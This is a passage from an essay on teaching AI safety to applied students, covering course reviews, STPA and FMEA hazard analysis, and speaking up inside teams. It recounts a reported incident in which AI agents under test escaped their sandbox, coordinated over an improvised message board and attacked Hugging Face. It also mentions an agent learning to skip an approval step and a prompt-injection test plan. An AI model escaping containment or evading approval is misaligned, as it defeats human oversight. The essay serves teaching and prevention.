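Stanford's CS120, an introduction to AI safety for undergraduates, focuses on robustness, attacks on models, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). A student-led course at Berkeley combines readings with two or three small projects, and a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon covers problems such as poisoned training data. Phan and colleagues rate only these three of the nine courses as having required and substantial technical practice. They rate BlueDot Impact, which runs courses outside universities, as partial,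 and the other five as limited or varying. The ratings are rough. For Princeton's seminar, their text describes coding projects that repeat or extend published safety research, but their table lists only readings, presentations and a talk, and rates the technical practice as limited.

The table has no column for raising or escalating a concern, so it can't show how many courses teach students to do this. Four courses with aims and assignments that are public in some detail allow a very small count: the Hong Kong elective, the course that Phan and colleagues taught at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, and two versions of a Michigan course called PubWRIT. All four teach students to recognise a problem, but only the two Michigan versions ask them to identify who should hear about it, and only the longer of those has them plan how to report wrongdoing. Four courses, two of them from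 one team, are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that a course designer is more likely to find a gap in teaching students how to report a problem than in teaching them to recognise one.

### Michigan's PubWRIT

PubWRIT stands for Public Welfare Responsibility and Intervention Training. Cech, a sociologist, and Finelli, an engineering professor, taught it as a one-credit elective in autumn 2024, for two hours a week over seven weeks. Eleven of the 16 students were taking master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, and the rest were undergraduates. More than three-quarters of the class had already done an internship or other engineering work.

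The opening module, on engineers' responsibilities, took two weeks. Students compared the IEEE code with ethics statements from companies including Google, Amazon Web Services, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and discussed what the companies had left out. They also recalled concerns they'd had at work or in a laboratory, and how they had handled them.

The next two weeks covered roadblocks. Students read about Google's retreat from its earlier support for ethics research, and about features of start-ups that make it hard to consider the public early on. They discussed why engineers come to regard public welfare as somebody else's subject, and how they might get round the obstacles. Ethics courses rarely include this material, which prepares students for the possibility that a sensible concern will be badly received. A course on codes alone would not prepare them for that.

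The last module, on intervention, also ran for two weeks. In one week, students analysed the structure of published opinion articles, then outlined their own. In the finished article of about 750 words, they had to describe an engineering issue, support their concern with three to five references, address one or two counterarguments, and state who should be told and what those people should do. The other week covered whistleblowing. Students read real cases and discussed taking concerns to supervisors, hotlines and regulators, along with the personal risks and legal protections. Groups then planned how they would report each of several examples of wrongdoing.

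In the final week, pairs of students wrote another opinion article and presented it in four or five minutes to an imagined audience, such as legislators or chief executives. Their topics included deepfakes, discriminatory hiring software and privacy in medical technology.

The teachers surveyed the class on the first and last days, using five-point scales. Students' worry about how technology affects Americans' privacy and security rose by a statistically significant amount. Several other answers changed as the teachers had hoped, but with 16 people those changes could be due to chance. One is also hard to interpret, because students agreed more strongly afterwards that their own discipline "emphasizes the social responsibilities of engineers", although they had spent two weeks of the course on how engineering neglects them. Perhaps they had this course in mind when they answered.

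Cech and Finelli rely on students' written comments to assess whether they learned how to intervene, the aim that matters most to escalation. One student wrote, "Now I know how to 'be' a whistleblower." Another felt better informed about the options. Every student reported progress towards at least one of the three aims, and nobody said that the material repeated an earlier course. These comments are encouraging, but students can feel ready to report a danger without being good at it.

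The students had chosen the course, so the teachers suspect that they already cared about the public more than most engineers do, and that students in a compulsory class might change more. It is also possible that students who choose a course are easier to persuade, and that those in a compulsory class would change less.

The course is oddly weighted as training for a junior employee. The module on intervention took four of the 14 hours, and about half of that went to writing for the public. Students discussed telling a supervisor as one option, but both articles they wrote were for outsiders. A student could pass without ever practising, in a role-play, how to tell a boss something unwelcome. The course also doesn't cover catastrophic risk separately or teach students a method for finding hazards in a system they are building.

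The earlier version, which Davis and colleagues taught in 2021, fit into two 50-minute sessions of an existing one-credit course on study and career skills, with 47 students enrolled. In the first session, students discussed the IEEE code and their previous training. In the second, they discussed incidents in which they could have used more training, and several asked for training in "appropriate conflict escalation behavior". Afterwards, 39 of them wrote a short public statement that named who should be notified. Their answers had little in common. One proposed messaging the company on social media, and another would speak to superiors and, if that failed, turn to the media. After speaking to superiors, students could go to safety officers, professional bodies and regulators before the media, but only if they know about them.

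### The course at Shibaura

The Shibaura course focuses on the technical half of the problem. It is a graduate elective, open to exchange students, with seven sessions of three and a half hours each. Thirty-five students took it in 2024, divided into seven groups. The teachers left out programming so that students with different backgrounds could take part.

The course begins with two weeks on machine learning and generative models. It then covers alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and the testing and governance of AI. Guest speakers cover topics such as AI agent safety. A typical session has about 100 minutes of lecture, an hour of group discussion, and half an hour for groups to present their conclusions and question each other.

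The main assignments are plans for evaluating a risk. In the fourth week, each team picks a failure, such as a model that states falsehoods with confidence, and proposes tests and one or two remedies. For the more detailed final project, the team has to set out the risks, who might be harmed, how to test for the danger, what result would count as success, and why the proposed remedy is suitable. If a team is worried that an email assistant will obey instructions hidden in incoming messages, it might write 200 such messages, decide beforehand that even one unauthorised reply is a failure, and propose that a person approve every reply that contains customer data. Setting the standard in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away as a launch date approaches.

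Nineteen of the 35 students answered a voluntary survey at the end of the course. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim on ethics and safety reasoning, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Phan and colleagues attributed some of the low scores to students who arrived knowing very little machine learning, a problem that applied master's degrees admitting graduates of any discipline may also face. Other students wanted short technical demonstrations or fewer guest talks. One group's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

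The 16 favourable answers are 84 per cent of the replies but only 46 per cent of the class, and nobody knows what the 16 students who didn't reply thought. The researchers acknowledge that a voluntary survey may attract satisfied students, and that a single survey can't show what effect the course had. They didn't test students before and after the course, and nobody marked the final reports blind against a fixed standard. Blind marking would have been particularly informative, since an expert can recognise a good evaluation plan.

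In the course, a plan names the people who could be harmed, but it doesn't have to name the person who could stop the project or say what the team will do if that person disagrees. The Shibaura course would prepare the graduate at the electricity distributor well for designing her tests of the switching agent, and PubWRIT would prepare her to write a decent article about the result. Neither course would have her rehearse a conversation in which she asks her team leader for more testing, with eleven weeks to go, and he refuses.

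Neither survey could have shown how students behave later, because both ended with the course, before anyone had anything to lose by speaking up. To find out, researchers would have to follow the students into their jobs and compare them with similar graduates who had not taken the course. Even then, they would find few cases. In a survey of American engineers that Cech describes in the University of Michigan interview, 17 per cent had faced an ethical concern at work serious enough to make them think about leaving. At that rate, about three of the 16 PubWRIT students and six of the 35 at Shibaura would ever face one, and hardly any of those concerns would involve a catastrophic risk.

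### Ten hours in an applied programme

Many applied programmes could not spare even the 14 hours that PubWRIT took. The following division of ten hours is an untested proposal for a degree with a team project and a placement.

| Hours | Where | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A required first-year course | Compare a professional code with an employer's ethics statement |
| 3 | The course on deploying AI systems | Look for hazards in a system they have built, and judge how bad each could get |
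| 2 | The team project | Tell someone playing the team leader about a fault that would delay delivery |
| 2 | Just before the placement | Work out who in a company can stop a launch, and practise going to that person after the team leader has refused |
| 1 | Just before the placement | Go through the routes outside the company with someone who knows the local law |
| 1 | After the placement | Discuss what they saw, leaving out confidential details |

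Half of the time goes to speaking up, escalation and outside routes because existing courses mostly leave these out. The three technical hours are easier to fit in, since students on a deployment course should be testing their systems anyway. The opinion article has been dropped because writing to a newspaper is seldom the right first move for a new employee, and a note to a manager can also teach students to argue from evidence.

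The hours on escalation come two weeks before the placement because students will probably take them more seriously then than in their first term. Spreading ten hours over several courses carries the usual risk of embedded teaching, which is that each lecturer leaves the subject to the others. One named person should therefore be responsible for all ten hours, including those that others teach.

At least one piece of work should count towards a grade. It could be a one-page note to someone with the authority to act, describing a fault, the evidence, what remains uncertain and what the writer wants done. However, according to Padiyath's review, students who see no value in an ethics exercise write whatever satisfies the marking scheme. If the scheme rewards alarm, these students will write alarming notes, so a student who investigates a fault and shows convincingly that it is minor should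 also be able to earn full marks.

Ten hours for each student can mean many more for staff. In a class of 60, a tutor who plays the reluctant team leader for ten minutes with every student needs ten hours for that exercise alone. Students can play the part for each other, which saves staff time, though they may give in too easily. A workable compromise is to give the student playing the team leader a written reason to refuse, such as a penalty for late delivery, and have the tutor move between groups.

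England's AI apprentices would need a different order because they are at work from the start. They need the hours on speaking up and escalation in their first weeks, and they can use their employer's organisation chart. The discussion after the placement could become a short meeting every few months, without the line manager present.

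## Teaching students to identify a catastrophic risk

Three hours in a deployment course are enough to teach one procedure for finding hazards and to work through it once. The steps go in this order:

1. Name the losses that matter.
2. List the hazards that could lead to those losses.
3. Trace how the system, or the people using it, could bring each hazard about.
4. Estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do.
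5. Set a threshold that triggers escalation.

Students who start with the technology tend to list faults they have already seen, such as a model inventing facts, and then look for something those faults could damage. A student who starts with the loss "people die of cold" has to ask what could cut off people's heating, and the cause may be in a part of the system that contains no AI.

Students often find hazards the hardest part to write down. A hazard is a state of the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes such states from "worst-case environmental conditions", so a freezing night is not a hazard. "The AI makes a mistake" is not one either, because it describes a cause. Students can check a hazard they have written by asking whether an inspector who walked in at that moment could tell that the system was in that state.

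Suppose the electricity distributor's agent will control 40 substations that together supply a large district. A substation is a site where lines meet and the switches are located, and each one can draw power from either of two routes, A and B. The losses include the deaths of residents or a repair worker and the destruction of equipment. Two of the hazards are that many substations have no live supply and that a line is live while somebody is working on it, and an inspector could check for both.

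### Four sources of danger

For the tracing step, students need some idea of where trouble comes from. Hendrycks (2024), in *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the opening chapter of a textbook from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sorts the sources into four groups. Each has a version at the distributor:

- Misuse means that somebody deliberately causes harm with an AI system. An intruder with a stolen password could tell the agent to disconnect the district.
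- Competitive pressure leads organisations to deploy systems before they are safe. The supplier may want to be first to market and cut its testing short.
- Organisational failure covers human error and the accidents that complex systems make more likely. After a quiet first year, the distributor could halve its night staff and leave nobody to notice a fault.
- Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, and people cannot correct it. An agent trained to keep outages short might learn to avoid an approval step that slows it down.

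The list is useful for prompting ideas but works poorly as a checklist. Competitive pressure mostly makes the other three risks more likely, rather than switching anything off by itself. An ordinary mistake by the agent, made within its permissions and with nobody attacking it, fits only loosely under organisational failure. A student who wrote one paragraph per heading could easily miss this kind of mistake, though it may be the most likely way for this agent to kill someone. To find it, students need to look more closely at how the parts of the system work together.

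### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, asks how each could fail, and works forward to the effect of each failure. In the common version, she then scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to rank the failures. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on system safety trace the method to an American military procedure of 1949.

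At the distributor, one row would cover the command checker, a program that screens the agent's commands before they reach the switches. If it crashed, bad commands would get through. The graduate might give this 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 30. Another row might cover the log, which sometimes records a command twice. That row might get 2, 9 and 4, which multiply to 72. A team that worked down the ranking would fix the log first. The team can avoid this by looking at every row with a high severity score before multiplying the scores.

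FMEA is quick to learn, and it makes students examine what is inside each box on their own diagrams. However, it starts from the failure of a part. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explains why this is not enough in complex systems, where parts can interact dangerously even when none has failed. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the part-by-part approach could not capture the new kinds of hazard that arose as engineers put more software into their systems, and in the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem.

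### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's model. The analyst starts with losses and hazards, as above, then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For the distributor, operators instruct the agent, the agent commands the switches, and sensors update a map of the network that both the agent and the command checker read. Repair crews also move switches by hand and report by telephone, so a diagram of the software alone would probably leave them out.

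The next step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some particular context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four ways in which this can happen. Here they are for the command "disconnect this substation from route A":

| What goes wrong with the command | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | Route A stays overloaded and its equipment burns out |
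| The agent gives it when it is unsafe | Route B is dead, so the substation loses all power |
| The timing or order is wrong | The substation leaves A before it has joined B |
| The effect has the wrong duration | The agent reconnects A while a crew is still working on it |

At this stage the analyst does not ask about causes or safeguards. Students find this difficult, and will want to delete the second example because they are sure the checker would stop it.

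Students ask how each unsafe command could come about only in the last step. The second command, for example, could come about during a storm, when a crew shuts down route B by hand and the map will not show this until the next update in ten minutes. Route A becomes overloaded, so the agent moves all 40 substations to B, which the map still shows as live. The checker passes every command because it reads the same map, and the district loses power.

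No component fails in this story. The map updates on schedule, the crew follows its instructions, and the agent makes a sensible choice from the information it has. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. An FMEA would include this case only if someone had thought to count an on-time map update as a failure.

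The analysis also suggests safeguards. The textbook chapter on component failure uses a bow tie diagram, with measures that make an accident less likely on the left and measures that limit the damage on the right. The left side would include a voltage sensor at each substation that blocks the switch when B is dead, whatever the map shows. A rule that the agent may move only three substations an hour without a person's approval would go on the right.

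It is still uncertain how well these methods work on AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that FMEA and STPA could help in principle, but that it was unclear whether anyone used them in practice. Researchers have since applied STPA to frontier AI systems, though it is easier to publish an analysis than to show that it prevented an accident. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes a trial of both methods on text-to-image systems. Four of its authors had trained in the methods or used them in industry, but none had ten years in safety engineering, and they thought experts would have improved the result. In an exercise, students may learn more from an hour with someone who has worked in a control room than from a second method.

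### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose the agent performs 2,000 switching actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, which makes 0.2 errors a day. If the checker catches 95 per cent of them, 0.01 a day get through, or 3.65 a year. If these errors occur independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−3.65), about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 97 per cent. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that 99.9995 per cent of actions produce no uncaught error. Students should do this calculation themselves to see how both percentages can describe the same agent.

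An average of 3.65 errors a year can still mean very different things. If the 40 substations fail independently, each has an uncaught error about once in eleven years, and somewhere in the district one substation goes dark every few months. If a single shared fault causes all the errors, they arrive 40 at a time:

| | 40 independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average substation errors a year | 3.65 | 3.65 |
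| Substations affected each time | 1 | 40 |
| Average time between events | About 3 months | About 11 years |
| Chance of an event in any one year | 97% | 9% |

When one substation goes dark, a crew can restore it within the hour. But if a shared fault takes out 40 on a freezing night, every heater in the district will draw power when it returns, so crews have to reconnect people in stages, and some may wait until morning. A manager who looked only at the average would miss this difference, and one who looked only at the chance of an event this year would prefer the shared fault.

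This also explains how the graduate's and the supplier's estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of 1,000. Suppose a blackout of the whole district kills about 500 people if it comes on one of the 40 coldest days of the year. With a shared fault, the chance of such a blackout is 0.091 × 40/365, or about one in 100 per year. If the faults were independent, the chance of all 40 substations failing on the same day would be effectively zero, well within the supplier's figure of less than one in 100,000.

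Her tests give her reason to believe in the shared fault. The checker's 95 per cent is an average over two kinds of error. It catches every command that names the wrong switch but misses every command that follows from an old map, so all the errors that get through are of the kind that can affect many substations at once. She may be too pessimistic, because an old map might usually affect only a few substations. If only a tenth of the uncaught errors come in batches of 40, the chance of disaster falls to about one in 1,000, which is still a hundred times the supplier's upper limit.

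A longer trial would hardly settle the question. If the shared fault occurs once in eleven years, the chance of seeing it during the eleven weeks before launch is about 2 per cent. A trial without a blackout would therefore be almost no evidence of safety, though it would reassure everybody. She would learn more in an afternoon by freezing the map in a test system and watching what the agent does.

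### A threshold that does not depend on the estimate

Some safety researchers would leave out the estimate. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, does not rely on how likely a failure is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, citing Leveson's argument that the probability is unknowable. The objection is fair for the graduate's estimate of one in 100, which depends on an assumption about shared faults that nobody has measured.

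Students should probably make the estimate anyway, because working it out shows them which assumption matters most and so what to test next. But escalation should not depend on it. If the rule is to escalate when the chance of disaster exceeds one in 1,000 a year, the supplier can always produce a smaller number. A better rule for the distributor would be to escalate the same day if one cause could cut off more than three substations and nothing independent of the agent would prevent it. The graduate can check both conditions without knowing any probability. For small, frequent errors, a rate works well enough because the team can count them.

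Before running the tests, the team should agree on the threshold with the people who will receive the warning. The graduate can then cite a threshold that her team leader has already accepted, though she will still have to explain the finding in terms he can act on.

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists what people at the company had seen by then.

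| Date | What was visible | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet against the rules | An internal team | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert, which led back to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call response staff | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service down, with signs that someone had taken control of it | Incident responders | They took it offline and fixed known weaknesses, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
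| 19 July | A further alert, about unusual account activity | Incident responders | They stopped the test, and the next day found the link to Hugging Face |

In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had already seen it twice. OpenAI still did not make the connection when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

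Agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so each sign had an innocent explanation. This is why a list of hazards helps. "Agents under test can reach systems outside the test" would be on any such list, and by late May the agents could already do so. The team that saw this only had to recognise the hazard and know to tell somebody with the authority to stop the test. It did not have to predict an attack on a particular company in July.

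It is easy to judge these people unfairly, because on-call staff see many alerts. How good their decision was on 27 June depends partly on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Others at the company may have seen the wider problem sooner. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story, reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes all such concerns seriously. If the story is right, training people to notice risks better would not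 have been enough.

OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, set a response for each level of severity, and make clear who may pause a test. Students can practise writing thresholds of this kind.

As an exercise, a lecturer could give students only what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, with the names changed, and ask what they would need to find out before letting the test continue. Half the class should get a version in which the alert turns out to be harmless, so that students don't learn that the right answer is always to stop.

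### What students recognise without help

Yu and colleagues surveyed technology students between November 2024 and February 2025, and discarded 50 incomplete or inconsistent responses. On a five-point scale, average concern about the named risks was 3.70. When the questionnaire asked about applications without naming a danger, average perceived risk was 2.98, although another table in the paper gives 3.10. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored only 3.14. The gap for bias was small enough to be due to chance.

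On recognizing risks in applications, computer science students averaged 3.14, data students 2.83 and the 23 students from other fields 3.11. The differences were not statistically significant, and the figures hardly support the abstract's claim that students in AI-related fields recognized these risks less.

The ratings also don't show whether a student could have explained what might go wrong. To measure that, a lecturer could describe a system with five planted hazards and five harmless oddities and count how many of each the students report before and after the course.

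Still, Yu and colleagues' advice to practise on cases without labels seems right, because a student given the heading "privacy risks" already knows what kind of risk to look for. People in industry appear to have a related difficulty. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites research in which practitioners struggled to connect the controls on single components with the hazards of a whole system.

### How the teaching goes wrong

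A course can make students fatalistic if it presents disaster as the natural end of AI development. Fatalistic students describe the danger vividly but then recommend something nobody could carry out, such as "society must rethink AI". Safety theory can have the same effect. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, and a student may conclude that testing is pointless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* draws a more useful lesson, which is to address whatever makes such accidents more likely, for instance by encouraging interpretable AI systems. For each hazard, lecturers can require students to propose at least one measure that a named person in the organisation could take within a month.

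When a method uses a table, students tend to fill it in mechanically. They cover all four kinds of unsafe command for every arrow on the diagram, but with entries like "agent gives wrong output" or "delay causes problems". An instructor can check for this by replacing the distributor's agent with a hotel's booking assistant in the student's text. If the text still makes sense, the student has not analysed the distributor's system. It is better to assign fewer commands and have students analyse them fully than to require a complete table.

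Severity scores also cause problems because a number looks like a finding. One student gives the old map a 4 and another gives it a 9, and neither can say why. They should have to write down how many people the fault would affect, for how long, and what would stop it from getting worse. Often they will find that they disagree about a fact they can look up, such as how long the hospital's generators run.

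Students who expect marks for raising alarms hand in 30 hazards, all rated "critical", from duplicate log entries to a blackout. Limiting them to two escalations forces them to compare the hazards.

### Catastrophe or all harms

Lecturers also disagree about which losses belong on the list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover all harms from AI. They are also unhappy with treating the field as a branch of safety engineering, so they might object to much of the method above.

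Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found a large body of work on problems in present systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. They see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It may put off researchers who come to safety from another angle, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general. The last drawback matters most in a classroom, because a student who thinks talk of AI takeover is silly may stop listening to the rest of the lecture.

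The review's count comes from a November 2023 search that covered mostly peer-reviewed papers and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The count therefore shows that there is a lot of work on everyday problems, but not what share of the whole field that work makes up.

On the other hand, employers are more likely to have a process for complaints and data protection than for an accident that has never happened, and a course on "all harms" can easily end up covering mainly the familiar ones. There is therefore a case for spending the three available hours on what students are least likely to learn at work.

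A broad course loses little if students who can trace how a hiring tool treats people unfairly can also trace how a system could cause a blackout. Otherwise, they need separate practice with the rare cases. None of the work described here tests whether the skill transfers.

A course can teach students to identify both frequent and catastrophic losses. The distributor's agent might keep total outage time low by always reconnecting dense districts first, which would leave the same villages waiting longest after every storm. A student who lists "some customers repeatedly wait longest" among the losses will find this problem with the same diagram and four questions used for the blackout. *Unsafe at any AUC* raises a fair doubt about whether the language of safety engineering can fully describe such a harm, and some aspects may need a discussion about fairness instead. A course might sensibly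 spend one of the three hours on a frequent harm like this and two on the blackout.

### What a marker should look for

The assignment could be a two-page analysis of one system, with the diagram attached. A marker can judge it by asking:

- Does each hazard describe a state of the whole system that somebody could check?
- Can a reader follow the path from a particular command to a particular loss, including why the existing safeguards would not stop it?
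- Has the student looked for a cause that could strike many places at once?
- Does each number have a source, and does the student say which assumption would change the answer most?
- Did the student fix the threshold before seeing the result, and would two people applying it to the same test reach the same decision?
- Does the analysis end with a test or a safeguard that someone at the organisation could actually carry out?

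The student's explanation of how a command leads to a loss deserves the most marks, because a student who gets it right can correct a bad estimate later, while a precise estimate of the wrong accident is useless. Markers should give no credit for the size of the imagined disaster. It also helps if two markers separately mark the same five scripts before marking the rest, because they may well disagree about what counts as a reason.

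## Teaching students to raise a concern inside a team

A student who can show how one out-of-date map could black out a district still has to tell somebody who would rather not hear it. Many people in that position say nothing, and course design should take their reasons into account. Some fear losing a visa, so a script for the conversation won't help them. Legal protection is no use to those who stay silent because they can't explain their own tests.

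### Why people stay silent

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work on software. Of these, 123 saw ethical issues in their employer's products, such as poor access for disabled users or the sale of personal data. About 19 per cent of the 123 rarely or never told more senior colleagues what they thought, and only 61 per cent felt that their employer valued their opinions. People who spoke to their seniors more often also reported more influence on the product. Perhaps speaking up more often gives people more influence, or perhaps people speak up more when somebody listens. Olson and colleagues recruited through a paid survey website and answers varied between countries, so the percentages don't describe any one workforce.

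*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much higher figure in October 2026. It found that 82 per cent of AI workers had at some point held back a concern about safety, capability or accuracy in a meeting because raising it felt risky. The figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Its respondents worked on AI, but it is not known how many there were or how the agency found them, so nobody can say whom they represent. The question was also so broad that someone who usually speaks up but once let a doubtful accuracy figure pass would be among the 82 per cent, but not among Olson's 19 per cent. The most common reasons for staying silent were fear of an industry blacklist (42 per cent) and fear of losing shares in the company (40 per cent), though a graduate at an electricity distributor probably has no shares to lose.

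*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of what happens when people do speak up. The researchers surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Because the engineers volunteered, the study can't show how common any experience is. The engineers had been coding for 17 years on average, but many still felt they had little power. Some had families to support. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly, so they take whatever is available. Another, who worked on aid projects, said a director had told him his career in the sector was pretty much over.

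One interviewee raised two concerns and got opposite responses. When he reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and traced it to a data entry mistake. Several well-known crane accidents had made everybody nervous. On another project, a client wanted software to round the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. His skill at speaking up is unlikely to explain the difference. The graduate's position is closer to the second case, because her team has a launch date and no accident to make anyone nervous.

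A team's psychological safety depends partly on such responses. In 1999, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for instance by discussing errors. She had earlier found that better-run hospital units reported more errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to mention them. A team leader who hears no concerns should therefore not assume that there are none.

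A friendly team can still lack psychological safety. Some of Widder's respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly or the owners had tried to bond with them. One found it easier to disagree with his manager when he worked remotely and felt less attached to the manager. Students on pleasant placements may need as much practice at raising concerns as those on unpleasant ones.

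Education may make students less likely to speak up. Erin Cech, who later co-taught Michigan's course on public welfare, followed more than 300 engineering students who entered four American universities in 2003. According to the Rice University press release *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), they were less concerned about public welfare when they left than when they arrived. Cech called this a "culture of disengagement" and blamed teaching that treats anything non-technical as irrelevant to solving a problem. A student who has learned this may see a blackout as the operations department's problem. However, Cech followed only engineering students, so some of the decline may come with age and might also appear in students of other subjects.

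Other people raise a concern but struggle to make themselves understood. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners and found that technical staff often lack training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among AI professionals who consistently raise concerns about fairness in organisations that reward speed.

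### Scripts that get firmer

Hospitals and airlines teach junior staff to raise a concern politely at first, then more firmly in fixed steps, a technique called graded assertiveness. It is meant to prevent hints such as the water works developer's remark that the retries "might be worth a look at some point".

The shortest version is CUS, which many American hospitals teach. The letters stand for three openings: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The speaker completes each with a fact and moves to the next if the answer doesn't deal with the danger. CUS works best when the whole team has learned it, because colleagues then know that the third phrase means they should stop and listen. In other teams, a manager may hear that phrase as one more opinion, so a new graduate should explain what she means by it.

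PACE, which comes from aviation, has four steps:

| Step | Purpose | What the graduate might say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Find out what the other person knows | "Does the command checker have its own data, or does it read the agent's map?" |
| Alert | State the danger | "They share one map. If it is out of date, the agent can move all 40 substations to a dead line." |
| Challenge | Ask for a particular change | "We shouldn't launch until something outside the agent can stop that. Can we limit it to three substations an hour?" |
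| Emergency | Act, or go to someone who can | "I'm taking this to the head of network operations today. Will you come with me?" |

A copilot may go through all four steps in half a minute and then take the controls. The graduate can't intervene directly, so her last step depends on someone else's authority, and she should find out whose before she starts. She may reasonably take an hour over the steps, but taking a week over each would use up a month of the time before launch.

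Under the two-challenge rule, a person who has raised a concern twice without getting an adequate answer must take further action. In a cockpit this can mean taking over from the captain, and in an office it usually means going to someone more senior. Students need to agree on what counts as an adequate answer. "Each substation has a voltage sensor that blocks the switch, and here is the test" would be adequate, and the graduate should then check the test and, if it holds up, drop the matter. "Good point, we'll keep an eye on it" is inadequate because nothing will change.

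The second challenge should add something to the first, such as a test result or a clearer account of who could get hurt. It can also end with a real question. A student who says "I see that the checker reads the agent's map, and I think it would miss an old one. What have I overlooked?" is still being firm, but she lets the team leader correct her if she is wrong.

### Rehearsing the conversation

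Mary Gentile designed Giving Voice to Values for business schools. It begins where many ethics classes end, with a person who has already decided what is right and has to get it done. A student prepares in four steps:

1. Write down what each person involved stands to gain or lose.
2. List the reasons they will probably give for refusing.
3. Prepare a reply to each, and look for anything that could help, such as data, an ally or a company rule.
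4. Say it aloud to a classmate, take the classmate's advice, and try again.

At the distributor, the team leader might tell the engineer that the supplier has tested the agent, that a delay would mean a penalty, or that she has been there only eight months. She can respond to the first objection by asking whether the supplier ever tested the agent with an old map, and to the second by offering a safeguard that might keep the launch date. The third objection is about her rather than the agent, so she can ask a more experienced engineer to repeat the test.

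Arguments that appeal to the organisation's own interests can work well. One of Widder's interviewees worried that a project to identify people from their faces would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team didn't have enough staff for it and persuaded them to build something easier, which only checks whether two photographs show the same person. But that argument would have failed as soon as the company hired more people. When lives are at risk, students can mention the cost of a delay or a lawsuit, but they should also say that people could die.

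Gentile's method assumes the speaker is right, which is a weakness in this setting because the graduate's estimate of the danger may be a thousand times too high. A student who has spent an hour polishing her replies may also find it harder to admit a mistake. One remedy is to require students to state in every script what evidence would change their minds.

In the two hours set aside during the team project, students can work in threes, with one raising a concern, one playing the team leader and one observing. The team leader gets a card with a reason to refuse. On a third of the cards, the reason should be good, such as a safeguard the speaker didn't know about, so that students also practise withdrawing a concern gracefully. The observer notes whether the speaker stated the danger in the first minute, whether she asked for a particular action, and what she did after the first refusal.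 The students then swap roles and use a new fault.

### The graduate's memo

A spoken concern is easy to forget, and it tends to get milder as one manager passes it to the next. A one-page note can reach the decision-maker in the tester's own words. It should include the evidence, the severity, what remains uncertain, the action the writer wants, and the deadline for a reply.

Suppose that the graduate has frozen the map in the test system, and that the team agreed on a threshold beforehand. She tells her team leader in person, so that the note doesn't take him by surprise, and sends it an hour later:

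> **To:** Team leader, switching agent project
> **Date:** Monday 14 December
> **Subject:** One out-of-date map can cut off all 40 substations
>
> I am asking you to decide by noon on Friday 18 December whether to add a safeguard before the launch on 1 March or postpone the launch.
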